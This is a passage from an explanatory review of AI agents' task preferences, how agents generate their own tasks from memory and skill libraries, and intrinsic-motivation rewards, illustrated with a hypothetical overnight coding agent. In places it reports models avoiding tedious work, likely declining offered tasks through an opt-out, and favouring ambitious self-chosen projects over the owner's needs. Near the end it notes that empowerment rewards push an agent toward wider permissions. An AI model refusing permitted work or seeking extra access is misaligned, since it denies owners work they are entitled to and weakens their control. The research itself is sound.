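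Wang and colleagues required 20 models from ten providers to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Half of the job types were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals) and half were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). When tedious and creative jobs required equally long outputs, the models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this gap was wider in more capable models. The overnight agent's file reformatting is the kind of work such a model would tend to avoid.

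A second experiment paired questions from ten categories, and a third paired professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which serves the same purpose as the Thurstonian one but uses a logistic curve, and added a term for position bias. The fitted scores typically implied a 97% chance that a model would choose a question from its favourite category over one from its least favourite. The models mostly agreed about questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, but agreed less about professional work, where correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6. They tended to favour scientific and technical work over real estate. Because the software cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) without warning the models, that experiment shows which job a model would start but not whether it would continue.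 Wang and colleagues also cite a concurrent study of revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues, which found only moderate internal coherence.

The AI company Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, covers task preferences. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes pairwise comparisons across 3,600 synthetic tasks. The strongest predictors of preference in all the models were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks involving complexity and autonomous exploration. An agent built on it might therefore favour an ambitious project over a short repair that its owner values more. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 also has a section on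 task preferences, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*. Wang and colleagues object that the cards they reviewed covered only one family of models and five features of tasks.

### Order, wording and context

Models sometimes choose the same letter even when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split. Across many models, this made the fitted utilities better at predicting answers that weren't used in the fit.

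Wang and colleagues consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them, so they prefer the figures that include models with strong position biases. In those figures, more capable models produced fewer cycles on the questions (a correlation of −0.67), but some of the weaker models were strongly biased. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, too weak to distinguish from chance. Averaging over both orders is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know the model's ranking. But an agent usually reads its list once, in one order, so its position bias affects what it does unless its software also asks in both orders.

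Rewording has given conflicting results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little across seven languages, or with altered punctuation, typing errors, rephrased questions and relabelled options. Putting long software logs before the question also made little difference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task the model was given when it made the choice. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied substantially. The implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

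These findings are compatible, because an unrelated log doesn't change the model's role, whereas a request for a Reddit post changes the writer and the audience. A model may have several fairly orderly rankings and use different ones in different settings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for a view of this kind, using comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. Neither work tested a choice of jobs, so it is less certain how far task preferences shift with context. A ranking obtained in an empty chat window may not carry over, so the owner of the overnight agent should run the forced choices with the agent's real prompt and memory files.

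Small changes in format can change a model's answers. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on well-being, scored from 42 to 294. Asking Claude Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Yet within each format, the answers to separate items were largely consistent with one another. A test that uses only one format can therefore produce consistent answers and still miss a large shift between formats.

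### Refusals, expected answers and the option to decline

A preference against harmful tasks may only reflect refusal training. *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of notes on the Claude 4 models, reports that Opus 4 rated 87.2% of harmful tasks below opting out. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so this figure would probably be similar even if the model had no preferences among other tasks. Comparisons among harmless tasks are more informative. Wang and colleagues removed harmful questions before their experiment, and sorting 40 words is as harmless as sorting 20, so refusal training does not readily explain the aversion to tedium.

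The model may also have learned what an assistant is supposed to say about itself. Mowshowitz believes that Claude Opus 4.7 gave approved answers about its preferences and experiences. Making the model do the task it chooses helps, because the researcher no longer relies on the model's description of itself. The model could still pick whatever task a good assistant would pick, but some of Wang and colleagues' results count against that explanation. The models tended to avoid tedious work and telling users unwelcome truths, though a model imitating a helpful assistant should be willing to do both.

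Imitation of people in general is harder to rule out. Human writing contains many complaints about dull work, and a model trained on it could learn to make the same choices. Wang and colleagues did not have the base models, the versions before assistant training, so they could not tell which preferences came from the original text and which came later. The origin of a preference matters more for removing it than for predicting what an agent will choose, which depends more on how stable the preference is.

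A forced choice also doesn't show whether the model would rather do neither task. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the fitted utilities have no natural zero. *Social Priors* (2026) sets one by adding an option to opt out, with its utility fixed at 0. Half of the paper's 60 core tasks are creative and half are tedious. Each task appears in versions that differ only in whether a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody benefits. In a further version, the model may choose freely.

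Suppose that opting out scores 1.00 on the scale used for the three invented tasks. Subtracting 1.00 from every score puts documentation at 0.36, tests at −0.16 and reformatting at −1.00. The order stays the same, but the model would choose documentation over opting out about 64% of the time, tests 44% and reformatting 16%. A designer who had seen only the forced choices would not know that the model was likely to turn down two of the three tasks.

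### Choices that carry a cost

Evidence that a model has a preference is more convincing if the model will give something up for it. Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could enter any room, read and answer letters, or wait.

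Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it could move between rooms for free. In the second, it received 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for its stated interests, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room, including 2 for its stated interests and 20 for criticism. The table gives the average number of letters each model read in the stated-interests room, then in the criticism room.

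| Model | Free movement | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Roughly equal | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

When they could move freely, the two Claude 4 models mostly did what their statements suggested. Opus 4 still read most about its stated interests under the fees and the rewards, though by a small margin when criticism paid better. Sonnet 4's preference almost disappeared under the fees and reversed under the rewards. Sonnet 3.7 had hardly any preference to begin with and pursued the coins.

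Tagliabue and Dung argue that choosing the least convenient room even a quarter of the time suggests a strong preference, given the tenfold price difference. That seems too generous, because the coins had no stated use and the model had been given no reason to save them. The fee also applied to entering a room rather than reading, so a model could pay 20 coins once and read all 20 letters. When rooms offered rewards, some models repeatedly entered and left the best-paying room without reading anything. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge these problems with the coins. A better test would make each letter use up something the model needed to finish its work, such as its remaining steps.

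In the reward condition, a counter with no stated purpose drew two of the three models away from the topics they had said they wanted. If the overnight agent's screen shows a running total of completed jobs, its owner should check whether the agent's ranking changes when the total is hidden.

### What a consistent ranking establishes

If a model's choices stay the same when the order of the tasks is swapped or their descriptions are reworded, contain few cycles, and fit a utility function that predicts new comparisons, the model has a stable disposition to choose some tasks over others in the settings tested. This is enough to predict which of two tasks it will choose, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is good. A program that always chose the task whose name came first alphabetically would produce no cycles and be unaffected by the order of the list, but its ranking would be unrelated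 to what its owner needs.

A consistent ranking may also have little effect on a model's behavior beyond its choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) obtained coherent rankings of outcomes from seven models. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal for greater effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could produce better work. The promised outcomes were things like lives saved or policies adopted, and a preference for the work itself might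 affect its quality more.

Some evidence suggests that models' rankings extend beyond answering A or B. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. But these answers still came in response to a question, and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the prompt supplied both tasks and told the model to pick one and begin. An agent acting unasked would have to notice an occasion for work, think of something to do and start without an instruction. Choosing between supplied tasks involves none of these steps, even when the model can decline both. A model that prefers writing documentation to declining may write it whenever a prompt offers the task, but still do nothing if no prompt arrives.

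## Forming candidate tasks from memory and skills

When nobody hands an agent a list of tasks, it has to make one. An agent with a memory and a store of skills can do this in five steps:

1. Record each task it attempts and how the attempt ended.
2. Retrieve the records that bear on the present situation.
3. Check which of its skills would work in that situation.
4. Generate candidate tasks.
5. Discard duplicates, and tasks it could not do or could never finish.

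A fault in an early step often becomes visible only later. For example, a missing record in step 1 can lead to a duplicate that step 5 fails to catch.

### Recording what happened

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent on Qwen3-4B with two kinds of memory. A buffer held every message of the current run and was cleared before the next one. The agent could also save notes for later runs in a file. The researchers told it to consult this file before proposing a task and to store a summary after finishing one.

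Without a user request, the agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Along with the calculator and the leap-year checker, it wrote a prime checker, a palindrome checker and a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It repeated tasks because it had either stored no record of them or recorded the result without the task. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next proposal sensibly but did not store the request, so the effect did not last.

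Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged the agent to store the task, the action and the outcome together. For the overnight agent, such a record might read "repair the login test; replaced a fixed delay; passed 50 of 50 runs". If the agent stored only the outcome, it could not identify which task to leave off its list on the next run.

These are qualitative observations of one small model, without counts, so they do not show how much the fuller records helped. A more capable model might record its work more reliably, but no model can consider a past task that left no trace in anything it reads. The agent could list its files, so its finished programs gave it some record of past tasks. But it often got stuck rereading the same files, even when the prompt encouraged it to explore them.

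A record should also show how each task ended. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a robot control system that marks each goal as pending, active, suspended, cancelled, satisfied or failed, and keeps the sequence of actions after the goal ends. A failed task may be worth trying another way, a suspended one only needs resuming, and a cancelled one may no longer be wanted. User feedback needs its own entry because it applies to tasks the agent has not yet proposed.

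An agent that fails at one goal may still have reached another. In *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), a simulated partner relabels an agent's failed attempt with whatever goal the agent did reach. If the overnight agent fails to repair a test but finds the library causing the fault, it can record "find the cause" as a completed task and propose replacing the library. The agent needs evidence for such entries, since a false one would mislead every later run that reads it.

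### Voyager's library and curriculum

The historical model for joining a skill library to a self-made curriculum is a program that played Minecraft, a game with no set ending in which players gather materials and craft tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around the language model GPT-4, which they did not retrain. It worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 received an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible, a description of the player's possessions and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposed the next task.
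2. Voyager retrieved the five stored programs most relevant to a plan for that task, and GPT-4 wrote a new program that could call them.
3. The program ran in the game, and GPT-4 revised it in response to error messages and feedback.
4. A separate GPT-4 prompt judged whether the task was complete. If so, the program entered the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager asked for another task, and it could return to the failed one later.

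Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Replacing its curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, because some tasks are too hard until the player has done others. Removing the check that a task was complete cut the number by 73%.

The library made little difference at first. Voyager took an average of 11 rounds to reach stone tools with it and 9 without it. Later, the version without a library tended to stop finding new items, and only the full version made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The researchers then put the player in a new world with no possessions and assigned four unfamiliar tasks. Here the library mainly saved time, since GPT-4 could usually work out the tasks without it. Voyager completed all twelve attempts with the library, averaging 18 to 21 rounds per task, and eleven without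 it, averaging 26 to 36.

The curriculum was also narrower than "diverse things" suggests. *VoyagerVision* (2025) observes that the prompt focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond, because the version of GPT-4 available at the time could not process images. Voyager therefore chose its next task, but usually from a type its designers had already decided on.

### How newer skill memories differ

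Voyager stored skills as code, adding each one after a single success. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces how skills have since spread to web browsing, phone apps and general computer use, often as packages built around a file of written instructions. Public registries now hold hundreds or thousands of them. Some systems also store when a skill applies. *EvoSkill-S1* (2026) describes Skill-Pro, which gives each skill conditions for starting, acting and stopping, much like the three parts of an option. An agent can then list the skills that currently apply without trying each one. *EvoSkill-S1* also describes ReasoningBank, which draws general lessons from both failures and successes.

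Other systems test a lesson before keeping it. In *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026), one model explores a software environment, proposes a task and completes it to show that it is possible. A second, smaller model attempts the task. If it fails, a third model writes a lesson, and the second tries again with the lesson in its prompt. The system keeps the lesson only if the second model then succeeds three times in a row before its total failures reach eight.

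On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, 90 such sessions raised the agent's success rate from 44.3% to 60.2%. Lessons from a single long exploration, in which the agent attempted no tasks, lowered it to 35.7%. When the agent kept lessons from attempts without retesting them, the rate was 54.5%, so most of the benefit came from attempting tasks.

Three successes in a row is a weaker test than it sounds, because the agent gets several chances at it. If a lesson is useless and each attempt succeeds by luck with probability p, then after the first failure there are seven more chances for a run of three, and the probability of keeping the lesson is

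P(keep) = 1 − (1 − p³)⁷

The test admits a useless lesson about 5% of the time when p = 0.2, but 61% of the time when p = 0.5. If it required only one success, those rates would be 79% and 99%. The test therefore works best on tasks the agent almost always fails without help.

Libraries also need upkeep. *Skill-V* (2026) revises stored skills when later results contradict them, and *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how useful each skill has been and removes ineffective ones. *SkillOps* (2026) looks for redundant and incompatible skills before the agent starts work. This helped agents that rely heavily on retrieval, but for some others it made no difference or conflicted with the repairs they made during a task. Letting a library grow can also reduce performance. When Edy and colleagues continued one run beyond 90 sessions, success fell to about 54%, partly because merging so many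 lessons introduced errors about when some of them applied.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how well agents carry out tasks set by benchmark designers, not how well they choose tasks. Edy and colleagues come closest to testing the proposed tasks. They ranked nine models by success on the generated tasks and on AppWorld's own test, and 34 of the 36 pairs of models came out in the same order. The generated tasks evidently demand similar abilities, but this result doesn't show whether they would be useful to the owner.

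### Retrieving records and matching skills

Many memory systems retrieve stored text by its similarity to a query, but an agent that has not yet thought of a task has no obvious query. Voyager avoided this problem by searching for skills only after GPT-4 had proposed a task. GPT-4 drew on lists of completed and failed tasks to make the proposal.

Similarity can be a poor guide to which lessons to retrieve, even during a task. In one comparison by Edy and colleagues, an agent received five lessons at each step. Two search methods gave success rates of 52.0% and 54.3%, and random selection gave 51.7%. These differences were not significant. Putting the whole merged collection in the prompt at the start gave 60.2%. Edy and colleagues suggest that a useful lesson often doesn't resemble the step it would help with. Their collection was small enough to fit in the prompt, but *SkillLens* (2026)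 cites benchmarks in which skill use became less reliable when agents searched large, noisy collections.

To propose tasks, the overnight agent should probably read a short list of every past task and its status, then fetch the details once it has a candidate. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate memory for the model that proposes practice tasks. This memory holds past tasks, the tools each one used, the reasons for failures, counts of overused and neglected tools, and facts about the environment, such as which accounts exist. Rejected tasks are also stored there so that the proposer can avoid them, but the model that carries out the tasks never reads lessons drawn from an impossible task.

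### Four ways to generate candidates

An agent can form new tasks by combining goals it has already achieved. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) placed an agent in a text-based kitchen. After each episode of 25 actions, a language model listed up to ten goals the agent had achieved, whatever it had been trying to do. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practised goals drawn at random from the accumulated list. The language model then read the previous episode and up to 60 achieved goals, and combined two to four of those goals into a new one.

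A goal combined from parts that have each succeeded before is often within reach, unless one part spoils the conditions for the next. Colas and colleagues noted in their earlier survey that simple sampling stays within effects the agent already knows. An agent called IMAGINE instead recombined the sentences that described its goals, which, according to Sigaud and colleagues, produced goals outside anything it had experienced. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out that picking up an apple is good preparation for picking up a carrot, but that language also makes it easy to combine words into unfeasible goals.

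An agent that uses goal reasoning keeps reviewing its goals and may change them, as *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) explains. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a version in which the agent compares what it expected with what it observes, explains any mismatch, and adopts a goal that deals with it. The overnight agent might expect 40 tests to pass but see only 37 pass. If last night's library update caused the failures, the new task is to reverse the update, but if a network fault caused them, it may be better to wait.

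When a plan fails, such an agent can also try another plan for the same goal, defer the goal until conditions change, or drop it and form a new one. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) adds a human trainer, who can offer a different goal and so change which goal the agent selects in similar situations.

Every candidate task formed from a violated expectation comes with evidence that something has changed, but the method depends on what the system expects. It would miss documentation that never existed, because the absence violates no expectation. A naive version would also propose investigating random noise in a log every night, because the noise violates any precise prediction.

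A **drive** is a quantity the agent tries to keep at or above a set level. *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent (D2A), which plays a person called Alice in a simulated house. The agent has 11 desires, including food, cleanliness and social contact, each rated from 0 to 10. At each step, each rating may fall by 1. The set levels depend on Alice's character, so an extremely sociable Alice needs a social level of 9 and a slightly sociable one needs 7. A language model receives the ratings as descriptions in words, proposes three activities, predicts how Alice would feel after each, and selects one.

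The researchers measured total dissatisfaction as

δ = Σ max(v*_d − v_d, 0)

where v_d is the current value of desire d and v*_d is its set level. With invented values, suppose Alice's food level is 2 against a set level of 8, her social level is 6 against 9, and her cleanliness is 9 against 8. Dissatisfaction is then 6 + 3 + 0 = 9, since extra cleanliness doesn't make up for hunger. A meal that restores her food level to 8 reduces the total to 3, while a telephone call that adds 2 to her social level reduces it only to 7.

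Over eight steps from random starting values, D2A reduced dissatisfaction more than three other language-model agents did. But the other agents could not see the desires used to score them, so this mainly shows that D2A pursues its own drives. When every desire started at 5, its advantage was not significant, and human participants did best. Generating several candidates helped, since a version that proposed only one activity at a time reduced dissatisfaction more slowly at first.

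**A language model prompted with its memory** can propose candidate tasks, as in Voyager and the agent of Nachkov and colleagues. The model can propose kinds of work that appear nowhere in its records, such as documentation, because it has read about many software projects. The same training also leads it to propose common programming exercises, such as palindrome checkers. Its proposals vary greatly with the prompt.

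| Generator | A candidate for the overnight agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past achievements | Repair the payment test, as it did the login test | Rarely suggests a new kind of work |
| Goal reasoning | Find out why three tests stopped passing | Needs an expectation; reacts to noise |
| Drives | Back up the project, because the last copy is too old | Covers only what the designer thought to measure |
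| Prompted language model | Write an installation guide | Suggests stock exercises and impossible tasks |

Designers can combine these methods, as D2A already does when it uses a language model to propose activities for its drives. In a practical overnight agent, mismatches and drives could trigger a task, and the language model could then work out what to do.

### Discarding unusable candidates

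A candidate task needs a condition that marks it as finished, and the agent must be able to bring that condition about. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) excludes general improvement from its definition of a goal because improvement has no end. It also excludes a wish for a sunny day because the agent can't make one happen. The agent therefore has to replace "improve the documentation" with something like "write an installation page for each supported system".

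Comparing the wording of tasks will miss many duplicates, since "write a prime checker" and "test whether numbers are prime" share few words. Comparing the files and tools each task would use also helps. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Learning What to Practice*, where they collect recurring causes of error to guide a trained question-setter. They search for similar entries, then have a language model confirm each match. Some tasks do need repeating, since a backup is due each week and a repaired test may break again. The agent should discard a repeat only if nothing relevant has changed since the last attempt.

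Language models can propose impossible tasks. Voyager's curriculum sometimes included making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. One simple check is whether the files, tools and permissions a task requires exist. Daedalus has its explorer do the whole task first, which is practical in a simulator that resets, but on a real project, trying the task would mean doing it. Choi and colleagues judge feasibility after an attempt and exclude infeasible tasks from the working memory. With their controls on what to practise and what to store, average scores on AppWorld rose from 53.1 to 70.2, compared with 55.6 after free exploration steered towards neglected tools.

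One failed attempt doesn't show that a task is impossible. The record of a failure should distinguish "there is no email tool" from "the repair did not work", because only the first rules out every method that depends on email.

### Signs of failure in the log

This invented log covers five nights of the overnight agent.

| Night | Proposed task | Stored record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
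| 1 | Write a prime checker | "Works up to 1,000" | Stock exercise; record omits the task |
| 2 | Test whether numbers are prime | "Done" | Repeats night 1 |
| 3 | Email users about missing pages | "Failed" | No email tool; record omits the reason |
| 4 | Ask users by email what to document | "Failed" | Repeats an impossible task |
| 5 | Repair the login test | "Repair login test; replaced fixed delay; passed 50 of 50 runs" | None |

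To explain a repeated task, the owner can check whether a usable record existed and whether it reached the prompt. If no usable record existed, the agent failed to store one. If a record existed but never reached the prompt, retrieval failed. If the record was in the prompt and the model proposed the task anyway, the duplicate filter needs improvement.

A prime checker could be a sensible task in a cryptography project, or it could be something the model would propose for any project. The owner can check by running the same generator on an unrelated project with an empty memory. Tasks that also appear there probably come from the model's training or prompt rather than from the project. To detect tasks beyond the agent's tools, the owner can count how many attempts stop at the first step because something is missing. Variety in the log doesn't show that the tasks are useful, since an agent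 could write a different useless program every night.

### Why the list has no order

Psychologists and roboticists use the word "affordance" for something that an object allows an agent to do, such as standing on a surface. Rolf and Asada say that affordances cover anything the agent could do, whether or not it wants to, whereas a goal involves a desire to do it. A stored skill is like an affordance in this way. A script for repairing tests makes repairs possible, but it isn't a reason to choose repairing tests over writing documentation.

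An agent needs a criterion to rank tasks using the facts in its memory. For example, the overnight agent's recent improvement at repairing tests is a reason to choose that task only under a rule that rewards improvement. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) reports a related principle from Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues, that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal serves another goal it already has.

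Some generators seem to rank tasks, but the order depends on criteria from outside the agent's memory and skills. D2A selects one activity from three using set levels that its designers derived from Alice's character, and Voyager's curriculum returns a single task based on an instruction to seek diversity. If the overnight agent had one drive for passing tests and another for documentation, its owner could reverse its priorities by changing the two set levels, without changing its memory or skills.

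## Scoring candidate tasks by what the agent would learn

An agent can rank its candidate tasks by how much it would learn from each one. This reward is intrinsic because the agent can calculate it from its own records alone, without knowing what its owner wants. Researchers have proposed several such rewards, and an agent can choose quite different tasks from the same list depending on which one it uses.

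To compare them, suppose the overnight agent has worked about eight hours a night for two months. The changes in solve rate below come from the earlier table, but the attempts and prediction errors are invented. A prediction error here means that what appeared next, such as a line in a log, differed from what the agent predicted.

| Candidate task | Attempts so far (n) | Novelty, 1/√n | Share of predictions that were wrong | Change in solve rate |
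|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reformat files | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B. Repair unreliable tests | 40 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C. Predict random noise in a log | 40 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0 |
| D. Write documentation | 21 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

### Novelty

A novelty reward is high for situations the agent has rarely met and falls each time it meets them again. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial without experiments, describes it as inversely related to the number of visits to a state. One simple formula is

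r = 1/√n

where n is the number of visits or, in the table, the number of attempts at a task. Under this rule the agent selects D, documentation. It can write four pages a night, so after five nights its count for documentation reaches 41, and B and C move into joint first place. Nothing in the rule favours repairing tests over predicting noise.

The result depends on what the agent counts as the same thing. If it counts tasks by their wording, a reworded duplicate is new. If it counts lines of the random log, almost every line is new and the reward never runs out. A count also doesn't show what the agent has learned. The overnight agent might master reformatting in two attempts, or learn nothing from forty attempts at a test. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes counting methods, which measure how often an agent has met a state, from other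 novelty measures, which depend on how well it has memorised the state.

Some implementations rescale novelty within each batch of recent episodes. Belikov points out that small differences can then keep earning high rewards even as episodes become more alike. A designer watching only the reward would not notice that exploration had narrowed.

### Prediction error

An agent with a forward model f, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, can reward itself for being wrong:

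r = ‖s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t))‖

The bars denote the prediction error, which is the distance between what happened and what the model predicted. A large error suggests the agent has found something it does not yet understand. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, report that seeking large errors works well if the agent can learn everything it meets and any noise is spread evenly.

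The noisy log meets neither condition. If each entry is a random digit from 0 to 9, the best possible predictor is wrong 90% of the time, even after a thousand nights. The agent therefore selects C, and C's lead grows as practice reduces the errors on the other tasks.

Events can also be unpredictable to an agent without being random. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that keeps running into a wall at high speed because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would require perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. The robot could damage itself while earning a high reward.

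A task's score depends on what the agent tries to predict. If it predicted only whether an attempt would succeed, C would be one of the easier tasks to predict, because the agent could guess failure and be right 95% of the time. B, with a solve rate of 0.55, would be the hardest. A designer could avoid the noisy log this way, but the agent would still get stuck on a task whose success depended on a coin toss.

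Belikov describes another remedy, in which the designer trains a second model to infer which action led from one state to the next, then measures surprise only in the features that this model uses. Noise that the agent cannot affect doesn't help identify its actions, so these features should mostly exclude it. The designer can also reward information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's estimate of the hidden state of the world. Random noise causes large prediction errors but little information gain. However, an agent could still earn this reward indefinitely by throwing a fair die, because every throw yields ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, of information about which of the six faces came up (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

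### Learning progress

Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions or competence over recent practice. In terms of error or solve rate, it is

LP = earlier error − current error, or LP = current solve rate − earlier solve rate

The agent's error on the noisy log has not changed, so its progress there is 0. Its progress is also 0 on file reformatting, where it has almost nothing left to learn. The agent selects B, whose solve rate has risen by 0.15, over D, whose solve rate has risen by 0.02.

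This reward assumes that the agent learns. The language model in Nachkov and colleagues' agent received no further training, so any real progress would have had to come from the agent's notes and files.

The agent must also compare its current error with its past error on the same kind of task. Oudeyer and colleagues describe earlier systems that compared a robot's current error with its recent error, even if the robot had changed activities in between. Under such a rule, the overnight agent could switch from predicting noise to reformatting files, and its error would fall from 0.90 to 0.01. It would receive a reward of 0.89 without having learned anything, and could earn it again by going back to the noise and then returning to the files.

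Their solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works as follows:

1. The robot stores every experience and, as experiences accumulate, divides the space of situations and actions into regions.
2. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
3. The robot lists possible actions, finds the region to which each belongs, and estimates progress from the recent fall in that region's errors.
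4. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.

In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy. The robot set the speed of each wheel and the frequency of a sound, then predicted its distance from the toy. One range of frequencies made the toy move at random. A second made it stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds in a way the robot could learn. A third made the toy jump to the robot, which made the distance easy to predict. The robot had no built-in information about these ranges.

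For about 250 steps, the progress-seeking robot made sounds from all three ranges equally often. It then focused on making the toy jump, and later on making it stand still, while mostly avoiding the sounds that made it move at random. The researchers compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that sought the largest errors, testing each on predictions about the stationary toy. Random action was best at first, because a third of the random robot's sounds stopped the toy. But over 100 repetitions, the progress-seeking robot reached its final level of accuracy about 2.6 times faster than the random one, and made smaller errors once there.

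The test covered only the part of the environment that the researchers had built to be worth learning. This fairly tests whether the robot could find that part, but it does not show that following learning progress leads a robot to what a user would consider worth learning. In another experiment by Oudeyer and colleagues, a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat also moved from easy situations to harder ones.

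### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extends the idea to everything an agent has observed. The agent stores its whole history and keeps improving a program that compresses it. Any regularity the program finds shortens the encoding. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes little space to write down and saves many bits in records of falling objects. The reward is the number of bits the agent saves by improving its compressor:

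r = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

where L(h) is the number of bits that each version of the compressor needs for the same history h.

Suppose the overnight agent has 1,000 results from the login test, about half of them failures, and needs 1,000 bits to store them. It then discovers that the test usually fails while a backup is running. If it already has the backup times and now needs only 200 bits to store the results and the new rule, it earns a reward of 800, one for each bit saved. It earns nothing for rediscovering the rule the next night.

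Schmidhuber uses two extreme cases to distinguish compression progress from ordinary surprise. An agent sitting in the dark can soon compress its history almost completely, while an agent watching white noise can never compress it. Neither can make further progress, so both should lose interest.

The reward depends on the compressor, since no general method can find the shortest program for every dataset. An agent with a weak compressor may treat a real pattern as noise. The number of bits saved also has little to do with a discovery's importance. Noticing that every line of a huge log starts with the same heading could save millions of bits, while finding the cause of a rare but serious crash might save a few dozen.

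### Empowerment

The rewards above depend on the agent's experience, but empowerment depends on what it could do next. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, meaning the largest amount of information the agent could send to its own sensors by acting on the world. Belikov gives the definition for a single step from state s:

E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

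I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the action, S′ is the next state and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy is high when the agent can reach many different states, and the second is low when each action has a predictable result. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action.

In the middle of a grid, an agent with four reliable moves can reach four cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so it can end up in only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In front of a noisy screen that the agent cannot affect, empowerment is 0, so this measure gives the agent no reason to choose task C.

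A short horizon can hide an agent's influence. Belikov gives an example in which an agent takes two actions, and the result depends on whether they were the same or different. The result becomes visible only after the second action. Neither action appears to have any effect when considered alone, but together they give the agent one bit of control.

The main failure is that the agent is drawn to anything with many settings. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and imagines an agent that keeps flipping a switch. The overnight agent could write any 20-digit binary number to a file and read it back, which would give it 20 bits of empowerment without repairing any tests. Belikov thinks all information-based rewards have this problem and that changing the agent will probably not solve it. He proposes experiments in which actions consume energy and become unreliable when energy is low, so the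 agent must leave its toy to recharge. Wider permissions would also increase a software agent's empowerment, so this reward raises concerns about power-seeking.

### Occupying future paths

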